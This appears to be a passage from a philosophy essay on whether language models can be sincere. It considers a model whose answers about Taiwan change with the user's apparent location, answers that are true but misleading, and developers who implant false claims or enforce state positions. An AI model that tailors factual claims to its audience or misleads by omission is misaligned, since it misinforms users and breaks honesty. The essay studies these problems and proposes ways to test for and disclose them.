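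Someone can lack a settled belief without being indifferent to the truth. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal yet act as if they assumed otherwise. He counts these as cases of in-between belief. Such people may have reached their view after careful thought, and so care whether it is true. For a model, we could ask whether good evidence changes its answers more than rephrasing the question does.

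If the contrary answers come from separate personas, we should compare each answer with the beliefs of the persona that gave it. If the assistant is only playing a role, it is more like an actor, who doesn't assert his lines, just as Robin didn't assert what was on her worksheet. But an audience knows that it is watching a play, while someone who types a question in Simplified characters hasn't asked the assistant to play a role. If the assistant adopts the role of an official without saying so, the user may reasonably think the official's view is the assistant's own.

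### Splits that follow who is asking

Suppose a model says that the PRC administers Taiwan when the user seems to be in the PRC, and denies it when the user seems to be anywhere else. The cue might be a city name, a time zone in the system prompt or a remark about school. The language of the conversation stays the same. Suppose also that the model's beliefs change with the cue, so it believes what it tells each user.

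None of the divided model's answers would be insincere, even in the treasure-hunt sense. Yet users in the PRC would be as misinformed as if a liar who knew that Taiwan governs itself had told them otherwise. A test such as MASK, which checks whether answers change under pressure, would not flag the divided model if the cue stayed the same throughout.

A wine merchant could tell the salesman who deals with restaurants that half of the harvest failed, which is true, and tell the one who deals with tourists that it was a record year. If both salesmen pass this on in good faith, neither lies to a customer, but the merchant has deceived the tourists. In a language model, the same weights produce the conflicting answers, and there may be no one who intends to deceive.

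The split could arise in at least three ways. Text from different places may describe Taiwan differently, so the model learns to associate each place with a view. Users may give better ratings to answers they agree with, and training on those ratings may lead the model to adopt whatever view its user seems to have. A developer may also build the split on purpose, to satisfy one government without annoying customers elsewhere.

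Eriksson reports Mitchell Green's definition of a signal as a feature that conveys information or misinformation and was designed, by a person or by evolution, for its ability to do so. By this definition, if a developer built the split so that users in the PRC would accept a false claim, the split itself is a misleading signal, even though the model never means to mislead. Training on user ratings is a less clear case, because it favours the split for pleasing people, and their false beliefs are a side effect. If the split only reflects the training text, it was not designed for its effect on users, so it is not a signal.

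A model can also mislead different audiences without saying anything false. In a story about Saint Athanasius, his persecutors row past him on a river and ask where the traitor Athanasius is. He replies, "Not far away," and they row on. He believes what he says, and it's true. Stokke calls such replies misleading but not lies, because the speaker only suggests the false conclusion and could withdraw it without contradicting himself, as Athanasius could have done by adding that he was the man they wanted. The reply still isn't sincere in Eriksson's demanding sense, since Athanasius knows it will make the men think he doesn't know where Athanasius is.

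A model could do something similar by telling a user in Beijing that most states do not recognise Taiwan, and a user in Taipei that Taiwan elects its own president. Both statements are true, but each user may think the matter is simpler than it is. The model resembles Athanasius if it had the missing fact available and left it out. If it supplies that fact as soon as the user asks what the other side would say, it probably had the fact available, although the question itself might have brought another fragment into use.

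To test whether a model has the information that its answers depend on the audience, a researcher could ask it, while it is talking to a user who seems to be in the PRC, what it would tell a user in London. If the cue has changed the model's belief, the model should expect to give both users the same answer, since it regards that answer as true. If it correctly predicts that it would tell the Londoner the opposite, it has the information, and it would be dishonest to keep answering without qualification. The model might have read that chatbots behave this way, so the researcher should also ask it to predict another company's model. If it predicted both models equally well, it would be showing general knowledge rather than insight into itself.

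Some answers should depend on who is asking. Travellers from Shanghai and London, for example, may need different documents to enter Taiwan. The worry about sincerity applies only to claims whose truth doesn't depend on the user, such as claims about which government issues those documents.

A model with this kind of split can be honest in every conversation and still be a bad source of information, because what it believes depends on who is listening. Lewis's beliefs also changed with something irrelevant, whether he was on the train, but not to match what his listeners already thought. People who asked him both on and off the train might have noticed the mistake. Users have little reason to check a model's answers when those answers match what they already believe.

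### The developer and the state

A model can be sincere even if its developer is dishonest. For example, a developer might use synthetic documents to implant a false claim that the model then repeats in good faith. On Augustine's definition, the developer would not have lied to the users, since it never told them anything, but it would have deceived them. If the model has beliefs, the developer would have deceived the model too.

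It is less clear whether a claim is dishonest when a government requires it. Officials in Beijing may sincerely believe that Taiwan is part of China, and requiring services to respect that view may be wrong for other reasons without being dishonest. It would be dishonest if officials knew that soldiers had fired on civilians in 1989 and required services to deny it. The developer's honesty is a separate question, because a company may repeat both claims to stay in business while believing neither.

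The state position in a chatbot's answer may work like Pentangeli's testimony when everybody knows the rules. A user in Beijing who knows what a public service is allowed to say can treat it as a formality that keeps the claim officially accepted. The reviewer of Stokke's book doubts that bald-faced lies are ever entirely free of deception, since a firm denial can make people wonder whether everyone else really knows the truth. This doubt is stronger for a chatbot, because many of its users don't know the rules. Someone in Nairobi who downloads a Chinese model, for example, may take the same sentence as information.

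Developers can also be at fault for what they do after they learn of a split. If training text divided Bolt's beliefs without anybody intending it, NVIDIA is responsible for an oversight at most. But if a developer learned of such a split and still described its model as neutral, that description would be dishonest even if the model was sincere. Some companies might prefer not to find out. Philosophers disagree about whether groups can deceive themselves, but a company that tested its model only in English because it feared the results in Chinese would resemble Carlos.

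A developer that must restrict its model's answers can still be honest by telling users about the restriction. It could show a short notice that answers on certain subjects follow legal requirements. Users could then treat the state position like Robin's worksheet, as words the speaker has to read out.
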